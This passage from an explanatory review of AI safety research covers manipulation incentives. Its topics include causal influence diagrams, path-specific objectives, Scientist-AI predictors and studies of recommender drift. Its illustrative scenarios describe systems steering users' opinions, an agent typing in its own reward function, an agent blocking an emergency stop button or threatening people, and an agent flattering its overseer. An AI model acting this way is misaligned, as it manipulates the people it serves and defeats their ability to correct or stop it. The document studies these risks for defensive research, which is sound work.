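and finds both 0.1 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no number satisfies the equation, as with Bob, the Scaffold can release one that comes close or release nothing. A Guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own estimates, also blocks any release that would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds under silence. If closure counted as a harm, publishing 0.9 would multiply its odds by 21 compared with silence (from 3:7 to 9:1), so a strict Guardrail would block it.

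Consequence-invariant training is supposed to keep the Predictor from developing preferences of its own. Developers may train it to predict the effects of releasing a forecast, but training may not reward or select a Predictor because of those effects. Developers therefore can't choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, since a version could look accurate by making the world predictable. They can still include later events as ordinary observations in the data for a future model.

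The paper's formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of going up equals the released forecast, as long as that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the number towards 5 without error by forecasting 0.75 whenever it was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. If up and down are equally likely beforehand, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat 5 and −5 alike, so it can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still keep the number near 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

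Real training will produce some errors that break this symmetry. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the training process and bound the risk that remains. Their main theorem says that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. The inequality follows easily from the definitions. The argument for safety depends on both numbers being small, and nobody can compute either directly.

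The researchers expect R to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's Guardrail would have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor with one wrong belief about what harms vulnerable people could misjudge most of those messages, so this calculation is weak evidence that R is small. The researchers suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute it.

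Other assumptions concern the whole system. The paper sets requirements for a Scientist AI but doesn't give a finished method for preparing the data. It measures safety against what the data support, and that could be wrong about the world. Consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, according to the paper. The Guardrail treats silence as the safe option, which fails when people need a warning. The paper also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents that others build on top of one.

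### Reporting a range that a rule has fixed

If a Scaffold publishes 0.1 because that makes the shop more likely to survive, it is steering the suppliers, even though its rules are open to inspection. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult oracles to act on the answers. But he worries that a capable system could learn to exploit the choice between equally correct forecasts. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance.

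For the bookshop, the oracle starts a list with 0.3, the chance of closure if it gives no answer. It then adds 0.1 to the list, the chance of closure if it announces 0.3. Announcing 0.1 would also lead to 0.1, as would announcing both numbers if suppliers treat them as low, so the list is complete. The oracle reports 0.1 and 0.3, or the range between them if its designers want an interval. Whichever part of that range suppliers take as their own forecast, the resulting chance of closure will still be within the range.

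Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, using a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski that doesn't require continuity. Even Bob has one, though if the oracle reports intervals, his is the whole range from 0 to 1, which is correct but useless. If forecasts have no influence, the set is just the ordinary single probability. For intervals, the smallest set runs from the probability when the oracle says nothing to the fixed point that repeatedly revising the forecast would reach from there, if two conditions hold. The reaction must rise smoothly with the forecast, and announcing a range must never produce a result outside the results of announcing the single numbers in it.

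Real readers may break the second condition, for example because a vague answer unsettles them. Heitzig works through the case of a startup founder whose investors also read the forecast. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability is 0.4 if no forecast is given. With readers who dislike vagueness, the smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points above that. A variant that includes every fixed point gives 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so designers still have to choose one, though they do so before anyone asks a question. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, but it can only observe their reactions to the answers it does give.

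The rule also doesn't account for what happens to the shop. Suppose the shop's chance of closing with no published forecast were 0.6 instead of 0.3. The rule would then report a range from 0.6 to 0.9, the suppliers would stop giving credit, and the shop would probably close. Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold could publish 0.1 and probably save the shop. But the people who wrote Scaffold's rules would have picked that forecast for its effect on the suppliers, who couldn't tell from it that 0.9 would have been just as accurate.

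## When a system gains by influencing people

Anyone who writes rules for choosing between forecasts knows that the forecast will influence its readers, but systems can also influence people without anyone planning it. Suppose a social network scores its recommender system, the program that picks which posts each user sees, by how often users click. If angry users click more, the program can raise its score by making users angry, much as the assistant in the meeting example could raise its score by slanting a message. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, shows how to look for such opportunities in a diagram of causes and effects.

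### The recommender's diagram

The drawing is a causal influence diagram, which has three kinds of node. A decision node represents something the agent chooses, a utility node represents something that adds to its reward, and a chance node represents anything else that matters. Arrows into chance and utility nodes come from their direct causes, while arrows into decision nodes come from what the agent can observe before it decides.

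The content-recommendation example has four nodes:

```
original opinion    -->  influenced opinion
posts               -->  influenced opinion
posts               -->  clicks
influenced opinion  -->  clicks
```

The decision is which posts to show the user. His original opinion is what he thinks before he sees them, and his influenced opinion is what he thinks afterwards. The reward is clicks, which depend directly on the posts, because some are more interesting than others, and also on his influenced opinion.

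The arrows don't contain any numbers, so we have to add a formula for each node, as in a structural causal model. Suppose "opinion" means how angry the user is about some political issue, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the program can show him calm posts or angry ones. His anger starts at 2. Calm posts leave it there, and angry posts raise it by 3, to 5. He clicks on 6 calm posts a day whatever his mood. With angry posts, his daily clicks equal his anger plus 2, so he clicks 7 times. The program therefore shows him angry posts. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives a reason to expect something similar in practice, which is that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

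### Wanting control and having it

An agent's value of control over a variable is how much more it could earn if it could also set that variable as it liked. If the program could start the user at 4 instead of 2, angry posts would raise him to 7 and he would click 9 times. In symbols, a variable X has positive value of control when

max over π and g of E[U | π, g] > max over π of E[U | π],

where U is the reward, π is the agent's policy (its rule for deciding) and g is a new rule for setting X. The user's original opinion passes this test, but the program can't do anything about it, because nothing it shows him today changes what he thought yesterday.

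An earlier definition of incentives, from 2019, ignored this difference. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that under that definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way of doing so. Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive also takes into account what the agent's decision can affect. To check for one:

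1. Find the agent's best policy and the reward it should expect.
2. Pick some other decision d, and work out what value X would have had after it.
3. Keep the best policy, but hold X at that value and work out the reward again.

If the reward changes for some d, whichever best policy we start from, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

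where c is whatever the agent can observe when it decides, X(d) is the value X would have had after decision d, and U(X(d)) is the reward with X held at that value. This is a nested counterfactual, because it puts one what-if (what would X have been?) inside another (what would the reward then be?).

The best policy is to show angry posts, which earns 7 clicks. If the program had shown calm posts, the user's influenced opinion would have had an anger level of 2. A user with that anger level who sees angry posts clicks only 4 times. Because the clicks fall from 7 to 4, the program has an incentive to influence this opinion. It has no such incentive for the original opinion, which has an anger level of 2 whether the posts are angry or calm, so the clicks stay at 7.

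The meeting example works the same way once the assistant has booked Tuesday. The slanted message is its best option, worth 0.85. If we hold the woman's choice to what it would have been after the neutral message, she picks Tuesday with probability 0.6, but slanting the message still subtracts 0.05, so the message is worth only 0.55. The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence her choice. It has no incentive to influence her calendar because its message can't fill her Thursday with appointments, even though a full Thursday would benefit it.

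### The path test

We can rule out many incentives without any formulas. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when we can follow the arrows from the decision through X to the reward. In the recommender's diagram, the arrows lead from the posts through the influenced opinion to the clicks. No arrow leads into the original opinion, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on it.

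The test is sound, meaning it never rules out an incentive that exists. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward. In the first case, X(d) is the value X has anyway. In the second, holding X at a different value doesn't change the reward. Either way, the two sides of the condition are equal whatever the formulas are.

The test is also complete, meaning that whenever such a path exists, some set of formulas produces the incentive. To construct one, let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and let the reward equal the last variable. Everything off the path is 0. The agent's best choice is then 1, which earns a reward of 1. Holding X at the value it would have had after a choice of 0 reduces the reward to 0, so there is an incentive on X. Therefore, no test based only on the arrows could correctly rule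 out more cases.

A designer can use the test to compare systems before building them. The designer can remove the incentive by removing the path, for example by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original opinion. Benthall and Lujan list other problems that researchers have studied with these and related diagrams, including AI systems that tamper with their own rewards, and classifiers that use proxies for protected characteristics such as race.

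*MONA* (2025) applies the test to agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so paths to reward run from the action through every later state of the world. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the only paths run through the state that the action directly produces. This removes the incentive that a chatbot could otherwise have to influence what a user will believe ten messages later. But the agent is still rewarded for approval, so if the user is the overseer, the chatbot could still gain by flattering him.

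### What a path doesn't tell us

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The designer might draw the arrow even if slanted messages had no effect on people, in which case the assistant would have no incentive. The diagram also doesn't show the size of the incentive, which depends on the formulas. In the meeting example, the assistant would lose 0.30 without its influence, but the diagram would be the same if a slanted message changed the mind of only one person in a thousand.

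Even a strong incentive may not lead to influence. Suppose the penalty for slanting the message is 0.40 instead of 0.05. The slanted message is now worth 0.50 and the neutral one 0.60, so the assistant sends the neutral one. If she received the neutral message but chose as she would have after the slanted one, the neutral message would be worth 0.90. That differs from 0.60, so by the definition the assistant has an incentive on her choice, but the penalty for slanting is larger than the gain from influencing her. An incentive can also favour leaving people alone. Carey notes that an agent penalised for changing users' opinions has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because it gains by keeping them where they were.

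A system can influence people even without a path from their opinions to its reward. Suppose the user clicked on angry posts 7 times a day whatever his mood. The arrow from his influenced opinion to the clicks would disappear, and so would the incentive to influence his opinion. The program would still show him angry posts, and his anger would still rise from 2 to 5. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such side effects. It exists when every best policy moves a variable by more than a chosen amount from its value under a baseline policy, such as showing calm posts. An impact incentive is possible whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision in the diagram, even if no path connects them.

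Another weakness is that two people can draw the same program differently. Carey discusses Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram uses the actual reward, paths to it run through the future state of the world, and the program has an incentive to influence that state. If the diagram uses the estimate, which depends only on the present situation and the action, the future state becomes a side effect. The program behaves the same in both cases, and its harmful effects could be just as finely tuned to its goal. A company could therefore make an incentive to change users' opinions disappear from the diagram by drawing its recommender with the estimate.

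Recent work on constructing the diagrams doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure that starts from a causal graph, which must already be correct, and adds a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own. Other variables get no value node, even if they matter through their effects, as a user's opinion does when it affects the clicks a program is rewarded for. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw a diagram of their task before acting and revise it as they learn more. People can inspect these diagrams, but if an agent leaves out the arrow from its message to the user's choice, the path test won't detect the incentive.

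The definition also covers only one decision at a time. Carey illustrates the problem with a two-dial lock that opens at 9-9, where the agent gains by turning one dial to 9 only if the other is also on 9. If the assistant could book a room on both days, it would likewise gain nothing from influencing which day the woman picks. The path test can still rule out an incentive in such cases. If we treat all the other decisions as chance nodes and find no path, there is no incentive, whatever the agent does at those decisions. Finding a path is less conclusive, because the incentive may exist under some policies and not others. Exact tests for several decisions are harder to find. In 2022, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the first complete one, for the related question of whether an agent would gain by observing a variable. It requires the agent to remember enough about its earlier decisions.

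### Whether a trained system follows its incentives

Carey and colleagues wrote that incentive analysis can imperfectly predict behaviour if we assume the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The assumption fails for the planner that takes the woman's choice as given. In the real world it has an incentive to influence her choice, but its model has no path from the message to that choice, so it sends the neutral message. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem.

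Training can also produce an agent whose goal isn't the reward in the diagram. In the video game CoinRun, a program earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In the diagram, it had an incentive to reach the coin. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the program ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. Running to the right had earned the full reward in training, so the rewards didn't distinguish it from looking for coins. Programs trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

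Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a similar result about honesty. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather, some of which its developers can't check, such as whether the sun was shining. An AI that reports what it believes and one that reports what the evaluators would mark as correct can earn the same rewards throughout training, then give different answers where the evaluators would be wrong. No training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest AI, even if the feedback in training is perfect. For the same reason, we can't be certain from a diagram of the training reward whether a recommender has learned to steer users' opinions.

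### Incentive and intention

Saying that a system aims to influence people's opinions is a claim about its reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines intention in a way that doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good, provided that it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

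In the meeting example, the steering planner sends the slanted message, which is worth 0.85. If the neutral message were guaranteed to have the same effect on the woman's choice, it would be worth 0.90, and the planner would have no reason to send the slanted one. The planner therefore intends to influence her. Carey proposes a reverse test, which checks whether the slanted message would still be worth more than the neutral one if it lost its effect on her. As shown earlier, it wouldn't, so this test gives the same answer.

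Intention requires the same kind of path as an instrumental control incentive, but an agent can have one without the other. When slanting carries a penalty of 0.40, the assistant has an incentive on her choice, yet it sends the neutral message to avoid the penalty, so it doesn't intend to influence her. An incentive depends on how the world works, whereas an intention depends on how the agent believes it works, so an agent that doesn't know its messages affect people can't intend to influence them that way.

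Agents often have more than one reason for acting, so Ward and colleagues let several outcomes count together, as long as none is superfluous. This helps with the ready-made template, which saves work and so adds 0.05 to the value of slanting instead of subtracting it. The steering planner then values the slanted message at 0.95. Guaranteeing the effect on her choice would raise the neutral message's value only to 0.90. Guaranteeing the saved work as well would raise it to 0.95, so the planner intends both. The planner that predicts her choice without steering it intends only to save work, because guaranteeing that alone would make the neutral message just as good.

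An outside observer usually can't read such numbers off a real system, but researchers can guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get him medical help. When the researchers told it to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

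The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or it may have recognised them and given more weight to avoiding harm after his remark. The researchers couldn't tell which, because the remark was meant to fix one outcome but may have changed what GPT-4 believed or was trying to do. Telling a chatbot that a user had already changed his mind, to test whether it had been trying to persuade him, would raise the same problem.

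*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to designers, who intend an outcome if causing it is the reason they designed the algorithm as they did. Designers who reward clicks without realising that angry users click more don't intend to make anyone angry, but the program they train may learn to make users angry on purpose.

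## Designing agents that do not aim at people's choices

Farquhar and colleagues suggest changing how a recommender credits its own actions, so that it gets no reward for influencing people's opinions in any direction. It still predicts what people will think and can adapt to it. A company that finds its recommender is making users angry could instead penalize anger, but it would then have to decide how angry people should be about politics, and the recommender would be rewarded for keeping their opinions where the company wanted them.

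### What makes part of the world delicate

Farquhar and his co-authors call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, because people disagree about which beliefs a machine should promote. A reward can be hard to specify for other reasons too. The law may forbid certain aims, for example a trading program aiming to move a share price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

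The method also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, having to type "Delete my_repo" before a program erases your files makes accidental deletion unlikely but won't stop a malicious intruder. The method suits things with this kind of protection because it removes the motive for an attack but does nothing to prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions.

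### Scoring a message without its effect on her choice

In the meeting example, the delicate state is the woman's choice of day. Suppose the assistant plans to book Tuesday and is deciding which message to send. A path-specific objective works like this:

1. The designer marks her choice as delicate.
2. The designer picks a baseline, here the neutral message.
3. The assistant forecasts her choice under the baseline, which gives Tuesday a probability of 0.6.
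4. The assistant scores each message with this forecast in place of the message's real effect on her choice. It counts all the message's other effects as usual.

As before, the neutral message scores 0.60 and the slanted one 0.55, because the extra work still counts and the extra Tuesdays don't. In general,

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where a is the action under consideration, ā is the baseline action, Z(ā) is the value the delicate state would have after the baseline, and U is the reward. An ordinary planner uses Z(a) instead.

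The expectation averages over the noise term in the formula for her choice. Suppose the noise term is 0.7, so she would pick Thursday after the neutral message and Tuesday after the slanted one. The slanted message would earn 0.95, but the objective scores it as if she had picked Thursday, so it gets −0.05.

An agent with many decisions to make assumes that it will keep following its current policy, and it uses the baseline forecast for the delicate state at every future step. In the causal diagram, this removes every path from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state. It has no incentive to preserve the state either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, see this as an advantage, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments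 or evidence.

### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to forecast the delicate state. A policy baseline simulates what would happen to it if the agent followed a trusted default policy. A state baseline uses a rule of thumb for how the state usually develops. A fixed baseline assumes the state won't change. They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful when a full simulation isn't possible. With any of them, the forecast must not depend on the action the agent is scoring, or the agent could gain by changing the delicate state.

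The three approaches can lead to different actions. Each day, the user in the previous section clicked on 6 calm posts whatever his mood, and on a number of angry posts equal to his anger level plus 2. Suppose his anger is 2 on Monday, but an election will raise it to 5 by Friday even if he sees only calm posts. The program is choosing Friday's posts in advance.

| Baseline | Forecast of his anger on Friday | Clicks credited to angry posts | Clicks credited to calm posts | Posts shown |
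|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: show calm posts all week | 5 | 7 | 6 | angry |
| State: anger rises 1.5 points in an election week | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | calm |
| Fixed: anger stays at Monday's level | 2 | 4 | 6 | calm |

With the policy baseline, which has the most accurate forecast, the program shows him angry posts because he would be angry enough to click on them anyway. The posts will make him even angrier, though the program isn't rewarded for that. The fixed baseline avoids this, but it would also make the program slow to detect a new interest, such as gardening.

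### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a world small enough to check by hand. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

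An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses a fixed baseline. When it considers barging, its forecast still has the person on the path afterwards, so it expects to earn nothing from the short way. It takes the long way and earns 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the forecast starts from there, and the agent takes the short way. (It has no reason to pull the person out, since it gets no credit for changing the person's position for the better either.)

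The researchers also ran an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally barges by accident and then takes the short way. It earned 1.43 on average. They also scored the agents on a second measure, which subtracts 11 for barging and which the agents didn't optimise. The ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the partly random agent 0.9. In a world this simple, a designer could add the penalty to the reward. The method is for situations in which nobody can list all the harms or say how large the penalty for each should be.

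### A recommender that tastes adapt to

The second test uses a simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built to study how training can expose a system to an unintended incentive. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender chooses an article to put at the top. Users who like what they see become more likely to return. Every user also becomes more interested in whatever topic the recommender shows. This rule is based on research that found people rate a false story as more accurate if they have seen it before.

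A recommender that learns only to predict the next click doesn't learn from its long-run effects on users. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which twenty recommenders train in parallel and, every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. A recommender can be selected for copying because it predicts its users well or because it has made them more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Recommenders trained this way caused more drift than ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy only when accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive to make users more predictable.

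Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because a site may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. They chose the contest's winners by scoring each recommender as if users had their baseline interests. They tried three baselines: interests fixed at their starting values, interests simulated under random recommendations, and interests updated by a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, the simulated baseline by marginally more. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

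Users' tastes still drifted. Users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topics narrows their tastes even without an incentive to do so. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers couldn't say how close the result came to ideal behaviour, because they didn't know how a recommender should ideally treat people's preferences.

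Krueger and colleagues had instead tried moving the recommenders between copies of the site, so that none stayed to benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in their simpler tests but not on the news site. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it, it slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the variety made the recommenders more accurate.

One of the simpler tests shows that training an agent to care only about its next reward may not be enough. The agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1, so an agent that counts only the present should never cooperate. Agents almost never did under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with large populations. With Q-learning, a standard learning method, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs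 out of five, even without population-based training. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation followed by a reward of 0 and defection by −0.5, and it credited the present move with the effect of the previous one.

### Frozen users and altered worlds

Everitt and colleagues propose a simpler way to protect a user's opinions. The designer trains a separate model of the user, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. In the anger example, a model of the user at anger level 2 predicts 4 clicks on angry posts and 6 on calm ones, so the recommender shows calm posts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline.

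The frozen model has to describe the original user. If the designer trains it on records of people who had already scrolled through angry posts all morning, it may predict 7 clicks on the next angry post, and the recommender will still earn credit for anger. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

Holtman goes further than replacing one forecast, and lets the designer alter the agent's second world model, the planning world, in any way that removes the unwanted incentive. In one example, an agent makes paperclips, and its operators can type a new reward function into a terminal if they find a mistake in the old one. An ordinary agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step, so it chooses to type. In Holtman's altered planning world, later signals from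 the terminal don't affect the reward, so the agent gains nothing by typing and makes paperclips. When the operators do type in a new function, the agent builds a new planning world around it.

Holtman also describes how such designs can fail. The agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, so it might still break up the terminal for scrap metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying metal closer by. The agent might also block access to an emergency stop button, even one that does nothing in the planning world. If threatening people would get more paperclips made, the threat might work better once nobody could reach the button. The people in the planning world have no working terminal, so the agent may expect an attack from them. It may then behave strangely towards real people, who have no such reason to attack.

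*Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's idea for handling a stop instruction in a way that stays closer to a real forecast. The agent plans for a mixture of worlds in which the instruction comes and worlds in which it doesn't, and treats the proportions as beyond its influence. The paper classes this as a special case of a path-specific objective. A robot carrying a tray of glasses could plan a route with places to put the tray down in case somebody tells it to stop, but it would gain nothing by making that instruction less likely. Holtman's agent with the stop button plans as if pressing the button had no effect, so it has no reason to prepare for being stopped.

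### Leaving people out of the model

A designer could also build an agent that knows as little about people as possible. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues for this using the example of a system that designs a city's transport network. If the system knows about transport but little about human judgement, and its plans look good to the people who check them, that is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plans might look good because the system tailored them to the checkers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam mark, which is weaker evidence of how well a student knows the subject if the student prepared by studying old papers.

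They also worry about design mistakes. If a system has accurate models of people, a small error is enough to make it use those models for manipulation. Path-specific objectives don't protect against this, because the planner still has the accurate forecast (the 0.9 in the meeting example) and only avoids using it for scoring.

But an assistant without any model of people couldn't arrange a meeting. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to find good uses for such systems, and that even a transport network is for people to use. This option is also ruled out for today's chatbots, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

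*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a debate on the proposal. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that it gives up the useful safeguard of supervising how a system reasons as well as its results, because the system would learn about people from their feedback. Garrabrant thought supervisors might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but had little hope that they could tell legitimate thoughts about humans from manipulative ones. Shah agreed that it would be better to direct AI towards physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing. That advice is practical even if nobody can build a powerful system that knows nothing about people.

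*AI Safety* (2026) points out that Bengio and colleagues' Predictor makes detailed forecasts of what people will do, but its training does not reward it for changing what they do. An assistant that used these forecasts to choose its messages would still need a rule for scoring those messages, and a path-specific objective could provide one.

### When unaimed influence does harm

The news-site simulation shows what can go wrong when the delicate state isn't stable, and the anger example shows how fast it can happen. Suppose a fault shows the user angry posts for a day, which raises his anger from 2 to 5. The next morning, a path-specific recommender that takes his present mood as its baseline credits angry posts with 7 clicks and calm ones with 6, so it shows him angry posts. His anger rises to 8, and the following day it credits angry posts with 10 clicks. The program never gains credit for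 making him angrier. The agent that used the short way after an accident also adapted to new circumstances, but doing so caused no further harm. Holding the baseline at the user's original anger level would stop the escalation.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, and they note that several earlier proposals depend on the same assumption without acknowledging it. Stability is much harder to prove than instability, which a single example can show. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences. But withstanding that pressure is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because rival campaigns pull voters in different directions, whereas a recommender that favours whatever gets the most clicks could push millions of people the same way.

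Whether such influence counts as accidental depends partly on how "incentive" is defined, though a user who gets angrier each day is affected either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition, which includes some influence that Everitt and colleagues' definition would treat as a side effect.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue for directly addressing a recommender's influence on users' preferences. They train a model on users' past clicks to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, then penalise changes that depart from a set of "safe" ones. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a shortsighted one did so less. By the researchers' measure,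 the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the shortsighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

Such a penalty could account for the user's rising anger, which a path-specific objective ignores. But it also gives the recommender an incentive to keep people's preferences on the approved course, even when someone has changed their mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe changes is likely to be complete, so the penalty will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders. Which method is better depends on whether people are in more danger from side effects or from a system with an incentive to influence their preferences.

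### What experiments can and can't measure

The assistant could easily check the baseline forecast in the meeting example by sending neutral messages to a few hundred people chosen at random and counting how many pick Tuesday. But when a plan has several steps, the calculation can require information that no experiment provides.

Suppose angry posts today make a user spend longer on the site. The extra time affects his clicks tomorrow both directly and by changing his opinions, and the designer wants to count only the direct effect. To score today's angry posts, the program has to estimate how often he would click tomorrow if he spent as long on the site as he would after angry posts but had the opinions he would have after calm ones. No real user is ever in that position. Researchers can show angry posts to some users and calm posts to others, but they can't observe how the same person would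 respond to each. Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects are generally impossible to identify from experiments beyond a single step without further assumptions. In a simulation, researchers can make these assumptions true because they write the rules.

A wrong estimate doesn't restore the agent's incentive to influence people's choices. If the assistant wrongly estimated that 50% of people pick Tuesday after a neutral message, the neutral message would score 0.50 and the slanted one 0.45, so it would still send the neutral one. But a poor estimate can make the agent worse at its job. If the assistant estimated that only 40% pick Tuesday, it would book the wrong day.

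The designer also has to draw the causal graph, find a way to observe states such as beliefs, and decide which of them are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this last decision ethically complicated. Their simulation did not treat loyalty as delicate, which makes sense if people return because the articles are good, but if they return out of compulsion, the program has an incentive to strengthen it.

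### Whose default counts

As the merging example showed, a designer can settle a dispute in advance by choosing the baseline. Baselines for opinions are just as open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the preferences people would develop with a random recommender to approximate those they would develop with none. But a random feed also shapes its readers, as in the news-site simulation, and few people would choose one.

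Doing nothing may seem a more neutral default. The AI researcher Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Steven Byrnes objects, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), that telling someone a plain fact can also change what they want. A path-specific objective with the same default is more lenient, because it doesn't penalise the AI for telling people things and only withholds credit for what they decide as a result.

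### An explainer with no stake in being understood

Byrnes thinks withholding that credit causes its own problem. He likes the idea of an AI that gives people information without trying to lead them to a particular conclusion, and thinks it fits our intuitions about manipulation well. But he expects the most important use of very capable AI to be discovering surprising truths and explaining them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer explanation. He doubts that an AI could explain something new and unintuitive if it didn't care whether people understood it.

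For example, the doctor who found a growth on a patient's scan could lower his risk of death from about 3.6% to 0.7% by explaining the figures for an hour, because he would be less likely to insist on the operation. An AI doctor that treats his choice as delicate, with a two-minute talk as its baseline, would score both talks as if his risk were 3.6%. It would then choose the two-minute talk because that takes less time.

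Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same problem in their first toy game, which is about bluffing. An army is usually strong but sometimes weak, and its enemy sees whether it defends or retreats before deciding whether to attack. The army earns 2 if the enemy doesn't attack and 1 for making the move that suits its strength. An ordinary agent defended even when weak, because bluffing earned 2 and retreating honestly earned 1. An agent whose path-specific objective ignored the effect on the enemy retreated when weak.

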